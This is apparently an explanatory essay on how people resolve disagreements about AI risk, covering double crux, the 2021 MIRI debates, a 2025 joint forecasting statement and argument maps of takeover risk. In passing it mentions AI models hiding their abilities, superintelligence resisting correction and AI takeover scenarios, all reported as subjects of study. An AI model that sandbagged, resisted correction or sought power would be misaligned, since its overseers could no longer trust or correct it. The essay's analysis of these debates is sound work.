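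Another commenter doubted that people will even imagine that one of their deep beliefs is false, and expected the same problem in conversations about AI and existential risk. Tyre accepts that this gets harder as people get upset, and that it is harder in public, where "this would change my mind" can sound like "this is true". For example, if the head of an AI company said, "I would stop work if my models were hiding their abilities", some listeners would conclude that he suspected they were. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a real dispute, and spends most of that time dealing with people's defensiveness and translating between their ways of thinking.

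### Why a shared crux may be rare

The main objection, which a critic raised on the online forum LessWrong, is that beliefs about complicated subjects usually rest on many moderately important considerations. If so, most people have no crux to find.

Suppose Lena and Karl both started at even odds that humanity will avoid an existential catastrophe from AI, and both are now 97% confident that it will. Lena has five independent reasons that each double the odds, so her odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or 97%. Karl has a single reason that multiplies the odds by 32.

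| | Odds with all reasons | Confidence | Odds after losing one reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 32 to 1 | 97% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Karl | 32 to 1 | 97% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Karl has a crux, but Lena doesn't, because refuting any one of her reasons would barely change her confidence. Even if that reason turned out to count against her view and halved the odds, she would still be at 8 to 1, or 89%.

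Lena's estimate of the chance of catastrophe has doubled, from 3% to 6%. She hasn't changed her mind in the ordinary sense, but a government might reasonably treat the increase as important news. A search for claims that would flip somebody's answer could miss a change like this.

A double crux also requires both people to share the same crux. The critic had a bet with someone about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, was doing good research. The critic expected to think much better of MIRI's work if they lost, but thought the other person could lose and still have a generally favourable view of it. The result of the bet was therefore close to a crux for the critic, but perhaps not for the other person.

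The critic also suggested a way to test whether a reported crux is real. Under the strict definition, a belief can't be true unless its crux is true, so nobody should be more confident of the belief than of the crux. Suppose a minister is 90% sure that a national pause in AI training would be a mistake. She says her crux is that other countries would carry on, and she gives that a 60% chance. Her numbers fail the strict test. They also fail a looser one, in which finding out that the crux is false only has to bring her down to 50%, because her confidence should then be at most 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Either she needs to change her numbers or she has other reasons that she hasn't mentioned. The critic predicted that at least a quarter of the cruxes people report would fail the strict test, and offered to bet on it.

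If people hold a view for many reasons, looking for a crux could even make their thinking worse. Two people might convince themselves that one consideration is decisive, agree on it, and become more confident in a conclusion that ignores most of the evidence. The critic preferred the approach of good philosophers, who present their strongest considerations, start with those most likely to change someone's mind, and stop when they would learn more from reading a book than from talking.

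### How defenders reply

Sabien replied that most people don't weigh evidence this carefully. They may list many reasons, but one often outweighs the rest, and some of the others are justifications they added later. He therefore expected careful reasoners to benefit less from the technique. That is a problem for using it with AI safety researchers, many of whom have spent years collecting arguments about AI risk.

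He also said how often people would have to be able to find a double crux for the technique to be worth keeping:

| Share of disagreements with a findable double crux | Sabien's view of the technique |
|---|---|
| 40–70% | Would value it highly |
| 25–40% | Would value it significantly, but not highly |
| 10–25% | Would lean towards no longer investigating it |
| Under 10% | Would be confused |

In a later exchange, Sabien, who defends the method, guessed that a person has a single crux perhaps a third of the time. Another forum user pointed out that if two people's chances are independent, both will have one only about a tenth of the time, and the two cruxes still have to match. The user suggested that a double crux might therefore be available in about 5% of disagreements, and Sabien said that sounded about right.

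This is below the lowest threshold in his table. He didn't conclude that the technique was useless, because by then CFAR was putting more weight on what he called its spirit: looking for your own cruxes, being concrete, and hiding less of your reasoning. The critic had already objected to this kind of defence, since people can do all those things without looking for a double crux. The habits may be worth teaching on their own, but the 5% figure suggests that we shouldn't expect most disputes to come down to a single shared question.

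Tyre defends the search for a single crux because he thinks single cruxes are more common than they look, since many separate reasons can depend on one background assumption. Somebody may have textbooks, school experiments and the authority of science behind her belief that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, but if she learned that she was on the Moon, none of them would matter. Similarly, an AI researcher might have a dozen reassuring observations about today's chatbots, all of which bear on future systems only if those systems work in roughly the same way. If Lena's five reasons in the example above all depended on such an assumption, they would not be independent, and she could lose them all at once.

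But people can cheat by bundling a dozen reasons into one big claim and calling it a crux. A participant in one of Tyre's training sessions had argued about whether advertising does more harm than good, and the "double crux" turned out to be how harmful its harmful parts are, which he felt just restated the disagreement. The assumption about future AI systems is more useful because researchers can study it separately from the question of catastrophe.

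Other defenders say that people who can't find a crux can look for whatever would change their views most, an idea that forecasting researchers have since turned into numerical measures. This is close to the critic's alternative. Tyre sometimes does something similar himself. *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* describes listing all the key considerations on paper and dealing with them one at a time. This needs a firm facilitator because people keep trying to jump between them.

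Tyre thinks double crux works best when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do. A CFAR staff member who signs as Dan gives similar examples, such as two founders who disagree about what their startup should focus on. Ruth and Omar's disagreement about their coding plan fits Tyre's description, but a dispute between strangers about the probability of extinction doesn't.

### Evidence on whether it works

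Sabien's handbook chapter says double crux had met with "some preliminary success" but had "yet to receive formal study". Most of the evidence on its use by people comes from CFAR itself.

At its workshops, CFAR had participants pair up, find something they disagreed about, and try to double crux for about 20 minutes, with staff nearby to help. Of 124 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. On average they rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10.

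The 49% is hard to reconcile with Sabien's 5%. The participants had chosen which disagreements to practise on, and these may have been easier than most. They also decided for themselves what counted, and they had just learned the technique from people they probably wanted to please, so they could easily have settled on a plausible claim and called it a crux. When another forum user described this scenario, Sabien agreed that it was plausible but said he had tried to allow for it in his own estimates.

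People who found a double crux rated their conversation 8.1 on average, while those who didn't rated it 7.6. There was a larger gap between people who had easily found an interesting disagreement, who gave an average of 8.1, and those who hadn't, who gave 7.1. So most of the value that people reported didn't depend on finding a double crux. This fits with a comment on *Double crux*, whose writer suspected that the technique works mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win.

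In an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. Sabien reports that the first group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but he gives no figures. He also noticed that only the first group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions. This could account for much of the difference, since Tyre attributes about 60% of the technique's power to being specific.

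CFAR's larger survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared 135 people's answers before a CFAR workshop with their answers about a year after it. They reported being happier and more effective at work, but the measures of cognitive bias and of how often they had useful conversations did not change significantly. The study had no control group, and the conversation questions were about self-improvement, so they wouldn't have detected better disagreements. The workshops ran from February 2014 to April 2015, and some participants may never have learned double crux.

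Tyre says he has seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, mostly between CFAR staff who knew the technique well. Even if he is right, finding the crux may not have been what resolved them, because colleagues who trust each other and have four hours to talk might have reached agreement without it. We can learn from testimony that a good result is possible, but not how often to expect one, especially when the testimony comes from people who developed the technique or paid to learn it. Critics asked for public examples, and the one who wrote the main objection looked at two published conversations and found good habits in both, but no double crux.

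Researchers have begun to test related ideas on language models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In one condition, the models debated and had to defend their original answers. In the other, which draws on double crux, they looked for the crux of their disagreement and could change their answers. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer. It was right 62.1% of the time after the crux-seeking conversations and 49.2% after the debates.

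The debating models weren't allowed to concede, so the crux-seeking models' freedom to switch answers may explain the difference better than their search for a crux. The judge also scored 57.0% when it read separate arguments from the two models, written without any discussion between them. The crux-seeking models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer, so most of its mistakes must have come from cases where they agreed on the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". People who use double crux could also agree on a wrong answer, and a study that counted only resolved disagreements would record that as a success.

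A second study, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models can name their cruxes in advance. It had models forecast basketball games and world events many times, and looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts differed. It also asked models to predict those questions beforehand. The predictions matched the actual differences less well than a random shuffle of the two lists would have. People may know their own minds better than language models do, but this result is a reason to test a stated crux, for instance by asking somebody for forecasts before and after they learn the answer.

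CFAR, which is offering workshops again according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, could run a better test on people. It could randomly assign pairs who disagree either to double crux or to the critic's method of working through the main considerations, and teach both groups to be specific. If both groups did equally well, that would mean the search for a single shared question adds little.

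## Named opponents in writing: the 2021 MIRI conversations and a 2025 joint statement

Most double crux conversations happen in private, so outsiders can't check what changed in them or why. Between September and November 2021, the AI safety organisation MIRI hosted chatroom debates between researchers who disagree about AI risk, then published the logs, which run to almost 200,000 words. In November 2025, two other teams with opposite expectations about AI wrote a much shorter document, a joint statement of what they agree on.

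### How MIRI ran the conversations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, took part in most of the conversations. His main opponents were Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback. Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman, Rohin Shah and a few others joined some sessions. MIRI describes the conversation logs as "deliberately highly unedited and raw".

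Ngo and Yudkowsky opened the series on September 5. They typed for about 90 minutes at a stretch while Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. He called breaks, pointed out possible cruxes and tried to stop the two from talking past each other. He and Ngo also kept running summaries in a shared document, where others could reply. The editors later fixed typos, reordered some messages to make the exchange easier to follow, and removed the names of people who didn't want to be cited, but cut nothing else of substance.

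Yudkowsky later saw a flaw in the format. He had come with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had come with questions, which Yudkowsky often seems to dodge as a result. He thought it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions. He also asked readers not to call any of his replies his "main" argument, because the arguments he makes depend on what the other person finds hard to accept. This makes cruxes harder to find in the logs, since the argument that fills the most pages may be the one Ngo resisted most, and Yudkowsky's view may not depend on it.

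### Ngo and Yudkowsky: from alignment to the use of theories

The two began with the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to do most of the alignment work. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few developers would have dangerously capable AI for three months to two years. He thought somebody would have to use it in that time to stop everyone else from destroying the world, which he called a pivotal act. Ngo suggested that speeding up alignment research could be such an act. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could do this would be even more dangerous than one that designed microscopic machines, since it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him.

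They then discussed whether an AI could be brilliant at science without having goals in the outside world. Ngo thought it plausible, since GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, could do some reasoning without pursuing much of anything. Yudkowsky compared building such an AI to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He made a partial exception for mathematics, because an AI might find proofs by combining a huge number of shallow patterns. He said he would switch to that research if one machine-checkable proof could save the world, but he knew of no such proof.

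Soares suggested a crux they might share, which was whether an AI capable of a pivotal act would by default try to steer the future. Ngo accepted this for alignment research and perhaps for some other pivotal acts, but not for all, and not necessarily for most. So they had only part of a double crux, even with a moderator looking for one.

On September 14, Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to Yudkowsky's record. He had written for years about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and uses the gains to make itself smarter still. AI had since made great progress without it. Ngo thought this showed that elegant theories explain less when applied to the real world, and suspected the same was true of Yudkowsky's theory that powerful AI will plan towards goals. Yudkowsky replied that his earlier theory was about what happens once AI is smart enough, and that something else had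 happened first, so the theory had not yet been tested.

Ngo answered that the argument for extinction therefore needs another premise, that nothing else will come along and make the theory irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to say such premises out loud. Here the two men did uncover a hidden assumption, though they still disagreed about how likely it was to hold.

Part of their disagreement came from the word "miracle". Yudkowsky had said that humanity needed one, and Ngo took this to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening. Yudkowsky meant any hopeful surprise that his model didn't predict, and he thought people should prepare to exploit one. He put the chance that such a surprise would save us below 10%, mainly because we seem so badly prepared. Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree".

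Their deeper disagreement emerged when they discussed expected utility theory, which describes agents as weighing how much they want each outcome by how likely it is. Ngo asked which of the theory's new predictions had proved correct. Yudkowsky replied that the theory predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect, even though everybody already knew this. He saw no alternative to reasoning from familiar facts, because we have only two examples of general intelligence to learn from, humans and natural selection. Ngo thought that people easily overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits data they have already seen, and that testing it on new predictions is almost the only reliable protection.

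Soares called this a possible "meta-crux" about which conclusions people may draw from which observations. If he was right, the same evidence could make Yudkowsky nearly certain and leave Ngo unsure. This looks like a root disagreement, because it would remain even if they settled any particular question about AI. It also resembles the distrust of long theoretical arguments that Lohn noticed among skeptics.

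Soares proposed that Ngo and Yudkowsky each paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type out, and they moved on. In the first session he had also doubted that he could summarise Ngo's position fairly. Ngo had summarised Yudkowsky's position and adjusted the wording after a reply. The logs therefore give some evidence that Ngo could state his opponent's view, but much less that Yudkowsky could.

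In October, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test of how far AI could get with shallow thinking. Ngo suggested giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and that a fair comparison would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and write their own. He also thought that rearranging other people's sentences had little to do with science, and he didn't trust peer review enough for a published AI-written paper to count for much. Ngo found this reasonable, but said it made tests they disagreed on harder to find. Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics by shallow methods, and Yudkowsky had much the same hunch.

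Yudkowsky also withheld some of his reasons. He said he had specific ideas about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. He thought these ideas supported his view, but that if they were right, publishing them would help somebody build AGI. This is a defensible reason to withhold them, but it means his opponents can't check what may be an important part of his case.

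### What Ngo concluded

Ngo reported that his views shifted somewhat. After the September 14 session he wrote that he hadn't "yet changed my mind much", but expected to move toward Yudkowsky's views as he thought them over, though probably not most of the way. In October, walking through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence will bring an abrupt change, but also made him expect to wait longer for it. These two changes might have cancelled out in a survey that asked him only about the total risk before and after.

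After the series, he concluded that their different attitudes towards abstract theories had limited the whole discussion, and that more debate would probably run into the same obstacle. He thought it might be more productive to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to work out its conclusions for oneself. Someone who managed this might find new ways to explain the worldview, which might lead to clearer cruxes.

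Ngo said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky found the theory more convincing because he understood it better or because he had different instincts about how far to trust such theories. If people who learn to think like Yudkowsky can then explain the missing details, the first explanation becomes more plausible. But months spent learning a coherent worldview could also make it seem truer than it is, which was Ngo's own worry about elegant theories. It would help if they wrote down some predictions before they started.

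### Christiano and Yudkowsky: why they couldn't find a bet

Christiano was more willing than Yudkowsky to make predictions. He argued that researchers already had the basic technology for AGI and that its impact would grow steadily and fairly predictably as they used more computing power. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to build AGI yet, and that once somebody figured it out, AGI would soon be able to save or destroy the world. If Christiano is right, people should have years to learn from systems that are useful but not yet lethal.

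In a conversation from late September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the Wright brothers' first flight. Yudkowsky pointed out that their aeroplane flew when earlier machines hadn't, and that nobody could have predicted this by studying the travel industry. Cotra explained that Christiano cares about the decades of investment before aeroplanes had much effect on travel. Christiano thinks AI has already had its first flight, perhaps with AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, while Yudkowsky thinks it is still to come. Both can accept all the facts of aviation history, so those facts won't settle their argument.

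They had the same difficulty with bets. Yudkowsky noted that each of them thought his own view fitted the present world well, so each was disappointed when he asked the other for a bold prediction. He imagined pointing to a trend that supported his view and hearing Christiano say he would bet on it too. Cotra suggested choosing a set of AI tests and betting on how many would show results above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted they could agree on what counted as above trend. He also expected most trends on such tests to continue, partly because developers aim at the tests.

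Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to testing their disagreement by accident, when they discussed a new AI system called EfficientZero in early November. It had reportedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, while an earlier system, MuZero, had used 200 million. Yudkowsky said that this result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. But an estimate that compared EfficientZero with a more efficient version of MuZero put the improvement at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that progress on this benchmark over the previous few years had been roughly fourfold, then twofold, then fourfold. He also pointed out that few people had worked on it.

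Karnofsky read the exchange and asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn his claim when the fourfold estimate appeared. Yudkowsky said this was a fair question and probably his fault. He explained that he had first thought the improvement was between ten and a hundred times, and that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software. Christiano later argued that if a huge jump would have counted against him, a boring result should count in his favour. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the result was more likely on Christiano's view, so people should trust that view slightly more. Without a written record, Karnofsky might never have noticed that Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn the original claim.

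The argument also turned up something close to a crux. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on world-changing AI coming out of a crowded, well-funded research field. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption", and that he would have been really surprised if the little-noticed Atari work had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots useful. Other people can watch for events of this kind, but Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name one, he was told that the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind.

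Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found it more interesting to disagree about the past. Yudkowsky compared AI with human evolution. Our ancestors' intelligence didn't let them outrun cheetahs until they could build cars, so an investor in speed would have ignored humans for almost their entire history. Christiano replied that he cared less about when AI makes a better robot than about when it starts to replace the people who design robots. He asked whether this would happen an hour or two years before AI could take over the world. This seems a much better question than whether progress will be "gradual", since two people could give different numbers and see who was closer. They then discussed whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an ordinary elephant, and Yudkowsky wondered if that was a crux for Christiano.

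### The mathematical-olympiad bet

The pair did agree on one public bet. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts of whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. They staked credibility instead of money. The table takes Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16% and shows how someone who trusted them equally at the start should divide that trust afterwards.

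| | Christiano's forecast | Yudkowsky's forecast | Trust in Christiano afterwards | Trust in Yudkowsky afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 33% | 67% |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 52% | 48% |

Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did, so a gold would double his weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would rise by only a tenth. Both men thought this outcome was more likely, so they expected people to learn very little from the bet. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the olympiad and that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

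According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that solved five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano had said that he would judge the bet on the 2025 contest and that the system had to exist beforehand. The results seem to meet his conditions, so Yudkowsky comes out ahead. Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Both models missed a problem that was much harder than anything AI had solved before, so that forecast seems to have held up, but Yudkowsky had never given a number to compare with it.

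The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI progress will be abrupt. Christiano suspected that most people in deep learning would have sided with Yudkowsky on the olympiad, which made him uneasy about the bet. Many of them presumably don't share Yudkowsky's view of AGI, so the gold medal raises their credibility along with his. One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* wrote that by this point they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement. Luck also mattered, because Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve.

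Christiano wrote in advance that success on the olympiad challenge might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and that he would raise it less if AI still couldn't solve the hardest problems. Few people in these disputes say beforehand how a result would change their views. Doing so is arguably more useful than the bet itself, because it makes the olympiad a test of Christiano's beliefs about AI in general, whatever Yudkowsky thinks.

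The two also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too would take a risk. They found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". Christiano offered at least a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, driven by automation. Yudkowsky could win this bet early only if the world was about to end, too soon for four such years, and winning would then be of little use to him. Christiano remarked that worldviews don't usually "get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

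### The 2025 joint statement

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025 and reached many more readers than their writers expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the first, think AI will probably transform the world within a decade. They expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the second, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations take years to learn how to use a new technology safely.

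Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, which Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on his conversations with everyone, and the others rewrote it until they felt it represented their views.

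All six agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They think AI could match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI should not control critical systems. They want outside audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they think it would be dangerous if a company's AI improved very rapidly in secret.

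Much of this agreement is conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI in the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. If decades pass without it, the *AI 2027* view will presumably have failed. Whether strong AGI arrives within a decade is therefore close to a double crux, but like many large cruxes, it nearly restates the original dispute. It may also be too late to act by the time the answer is clear. The six say that some of them are working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures earlier. A reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, but the statement contains no answer.

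The remaining disputes help explain why such measurements are hard to design. Both sides expect AI to do extremely well on tests and think tests exaggerate how useful it is, but they disagree about how much. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen treat some tests of research engineering as important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests measure the wrong things, and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. A record score would therefore barely change Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though the other three would count it as support for theirs.

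They also disagree about what limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which limits how fast AI can advance. The *AI 2027* group expects automated research to overcome such limits. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in ways of controlling AI that don't depend on its goals, while the *AI 2027* group expects these to fail once AI is far more capable than people.

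This makes a middle position hard to define. Someone who expects strong AGI in 2045 could agree with either camp about what will cause it, even though her date seems to put her halfway between them. She might think that real-world experience sets the pace and that 20 years is enough, which would make her a fairly optimistic follower of Narayanan and Kapoor. Or she might think that automated research will cause an explosion that starts late, which would make her a patient follower of Kokotajlo. She would probably want different policies in each case.

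### Reading a raw log and a joint draft

The chat logs preserve mistakes and corrections that a polished text would have removed. Yudkowsky wrote in September 2021 that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on sale. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested the wording "would not be the least bit surprised if" instead. Readers can see both versions, but quoting only the first would misrepresent him. Readers also can't easily tell which of the thousands of messages he would still defend.

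The joint statement takes only a few minutes to read, and all six authors endorse every sentence. But readers can't see who gave way. If Narayanan deleted a strong claim from Carlini's first draft, or Lifland softened one to keep the group together, the final text looks the same as if everyone had agreed from the start.

Joint drafting also favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. Asterisk reports that all of them think strong AGI "will probably not arrive before 2029". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, so he may have given it about a 40% chance of arriving before then, and the statement says his group agrees "only barely". Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect it any time soon, presumably gave it a chance near zero. The difference would matter a lot to a government deciding whether to prepare for strong AGI by 2028.

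The *AI 2027* group's median dates for strong AGI moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April to 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the statement. The talks took place during the same months, but the group attributes the change to events and to improvements in its forecasting model, and doesn't mention Narayanan and Kapoor. The workshop does seem to have changed the participants' beliefs about each other, since they were surprised by how similar their forecasts for the next few years were. Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar experience in 2021.

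A future group could learn more by having each person privately write down a probability for every proposed sentence, before the first meeting and again after the last draft. If Kokotajlo gave a sentence 40% both times and Narayanan gave it 1% both times, readers would know that the two had agreed only on the wording.

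## Argument maps of AI risk: from the Cottier and Shah diagram to a model with probabilities

An argument map is a diagram that shows which claims in a debate depend on which others, so readers of a long debate don't have to work this out for themselves. A mapmaker can draw one without bringing the opponents together. In 2019 two AI safety researchers, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, mapped the disputes in their field. A larger team then tried to turn their map into a model that would calculate the probability of catastrophe.

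### Claims, links and alternatives

To map an argument, you write each claim in its own box and put the conclusion at the top. You put the reasons and objections below it, joined to it by arrows, and the reasons for those reasons further down. Suppose the conclusion is that governments should license large AI training runs. One reason might be that some runs will produce dangerous systems, and another that officials could recognise those runs in advance. These two reasons support the conclusion only together, because licences won't help against a danger that officials can't recognise, so the mapmaker joins them before linking them to the conclusion. The claim that licence fees would pay for safety research gets its own arrow, since it would still support the conclusion if the other two were false.

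A map of a dispute also needs a separate arrow for each answer people give to a question, showing where that answer leads. Someone who thinks officials couldn't spot a dangerous training run might want a ban on all large runs, or no rules at all.

Engineers draw similar diagrams to study accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the fault tree, a method from the nuclear industry. Engineers start with an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) mapped how self-improving AI could lead to disaster, basing its structure on published work. Such models show how a catastrophe could happen, while an argument map can also include people's reasons for thinking it won't.

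### The 2019 diagram

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Cottier and Shah phrased the controversial hypotheses as questions and linked them to scenarios, arguments and research approaches. Arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" lead from the questions.

Cottier and Shah think one strong crux is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent that pursues its goals without limit. People who say yes have reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a proof that an AI is safe. People who say no may expect "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. Others would defer the question because they think nobody understands agency well enough yet.

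The neighbouring boxes show why a map can be more useful than a poll. Two people might both expect AI services to come first. But one might also expect agents to follow, either because companies will build them for their efficiency or because they will emerge by accident, much as natural selection for reproduction produced humans who often want other things. A poll limited to the first AGI would group the two together, though one is probably much more worried than the other.

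Cottier and Shah also distinguish a sudden jump in AI's abilities before AGI from one after it, and they say published work often blurs the two. Someone who expects steady progress up to AGI and a jump afterwards would agree with Christiano about the first period and be closer to Yudkowsky about the second.

The arrows in the diagram stand for evidence, or for what Cottier and Shah call "soft relations", and don't mean that one claim proves another. Cottier and Shah also tell readers to check the reasoning beside an arrow before following it.

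Cottier and Shah left out some premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as orthogonality, the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This saves space, but a skeptic from outside the field may reject orthogonality. The diagram can therefore help two safety researchers find where they disagree but be of little use to a safety researcher arguing with an economist. Cottier and Shah also included only ideas that somebody had explained well enough for them to find plausible.

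Readers soon found gaps in the diagram. One asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to humans being economically outcompeted. The mapmaker who replied was no longer certain, months after drawing it, so he worked out a likely reason. He said that another possible arrow hadn't been strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". In 2021 a second reader noticed that no arrow led from AI services to correcting mistakes as we go, although good tools should make that easier. Readers can't tell whether a missing arrow means that Cottier and Shah saw no connection or that they had no room for it.

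Another commenter pointed out that the diagram has no box for whether AI developers will be careful without being forced to. The reply agreed that this was a crux and mentioned that others were working on larger models.

### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built one of those larger models and published a preliminary version as a series of posts in 2021. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and Cottier joined it. The team planned to expand the 2019 diagram first and add experts' probabilities later. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, divides the subject into modules, each with its own map.

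| Module | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What cases such as human evolution suggest about machine intelligence |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Which technologies could lead there, and when |
| Takeoff | Whether progress will jump, and whether AI will improve itself |
| Learned optimization | Whether training will produce systems with goals of their own |
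| Safety research | Whether current research agendas could make AI safe |
| Failure modes | How people might lose control, suddenly or gradually |

The modules feed into one another. For example, whether advanced AI behaves like an agent affects whether it will try to redesign itself. That in turn affects how fast progress could become, and so how likely a catastrophe is. An arrow means that learning about one claim should change the probability of another, even if neither causes the other.

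The team took most of the structure from the literature and its own understanding, then revised it after feedback from outside researchers. It built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating decision models. The obvious alternative was a Bayesian network, which needs a probability for every combination of inputs. A yes-or-no claim that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. In Analytica, the team could write a formula instead and store different people's answers side by side. But it couldn't easily use Analytica to infer the likely causes of an observed event, as it could with a Bayesian network.

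The team made little progress on its plan to ask experts for numbers. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the series, explains that the team first had to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same words.

The team therefore tried a method from anthropology. It wrote AI safety terms on cards and asked people to sort them into groups and add any they thought were missing. An interviewer asked why they had put certain cards together and whether others would agree. When the team wrote the post, it had tested the method only internally and had not found a good way to summarise the results. The 2022 report describes "initial" software that can take probability estimates, but this is not yet a map filled with experts' answers.

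A later article from the project, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, does contain experts' probabilities, but for a much simpler model. It uses an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six claims. The first is that such AI will be possible to build, and the last is that its takeover would destroy humanity's potential. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had already asked reviewers for their own six probabilities, and the MTAIR team reused them. The reviewers' median estimate of the overall risk was about 9%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

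The article's best evidence that models can bring opponents together comes from California, where 22 organisations had argued for years about what to do with old oil platforms. After modellers got them to discuss specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 agreed on a plan. This is encouraging, but the account comes from advocates of modelling, and we don't know what would have happened without a model. The organisations were also choosing between plans for known structures, whereas people who disagree about AI risk can't agree on what the future system will be.

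### Finding a crux in a chain

Once two people accept the same chain, they can work out which of their estimates matters most. Suppose Iris and Viktor both give an 80% chance that someone will build AI capable of planning a takeover this century. Each then calculates 0.8 × *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that such an AI would try and *b* is the chance that it would succeed if it tried. We can compare their cruxes by putting Viktor's numbers into Iris's chain one at a time.

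| | *a* | *b* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Iris with Viktor's *a* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Iris with Viktor's *b* | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2% |
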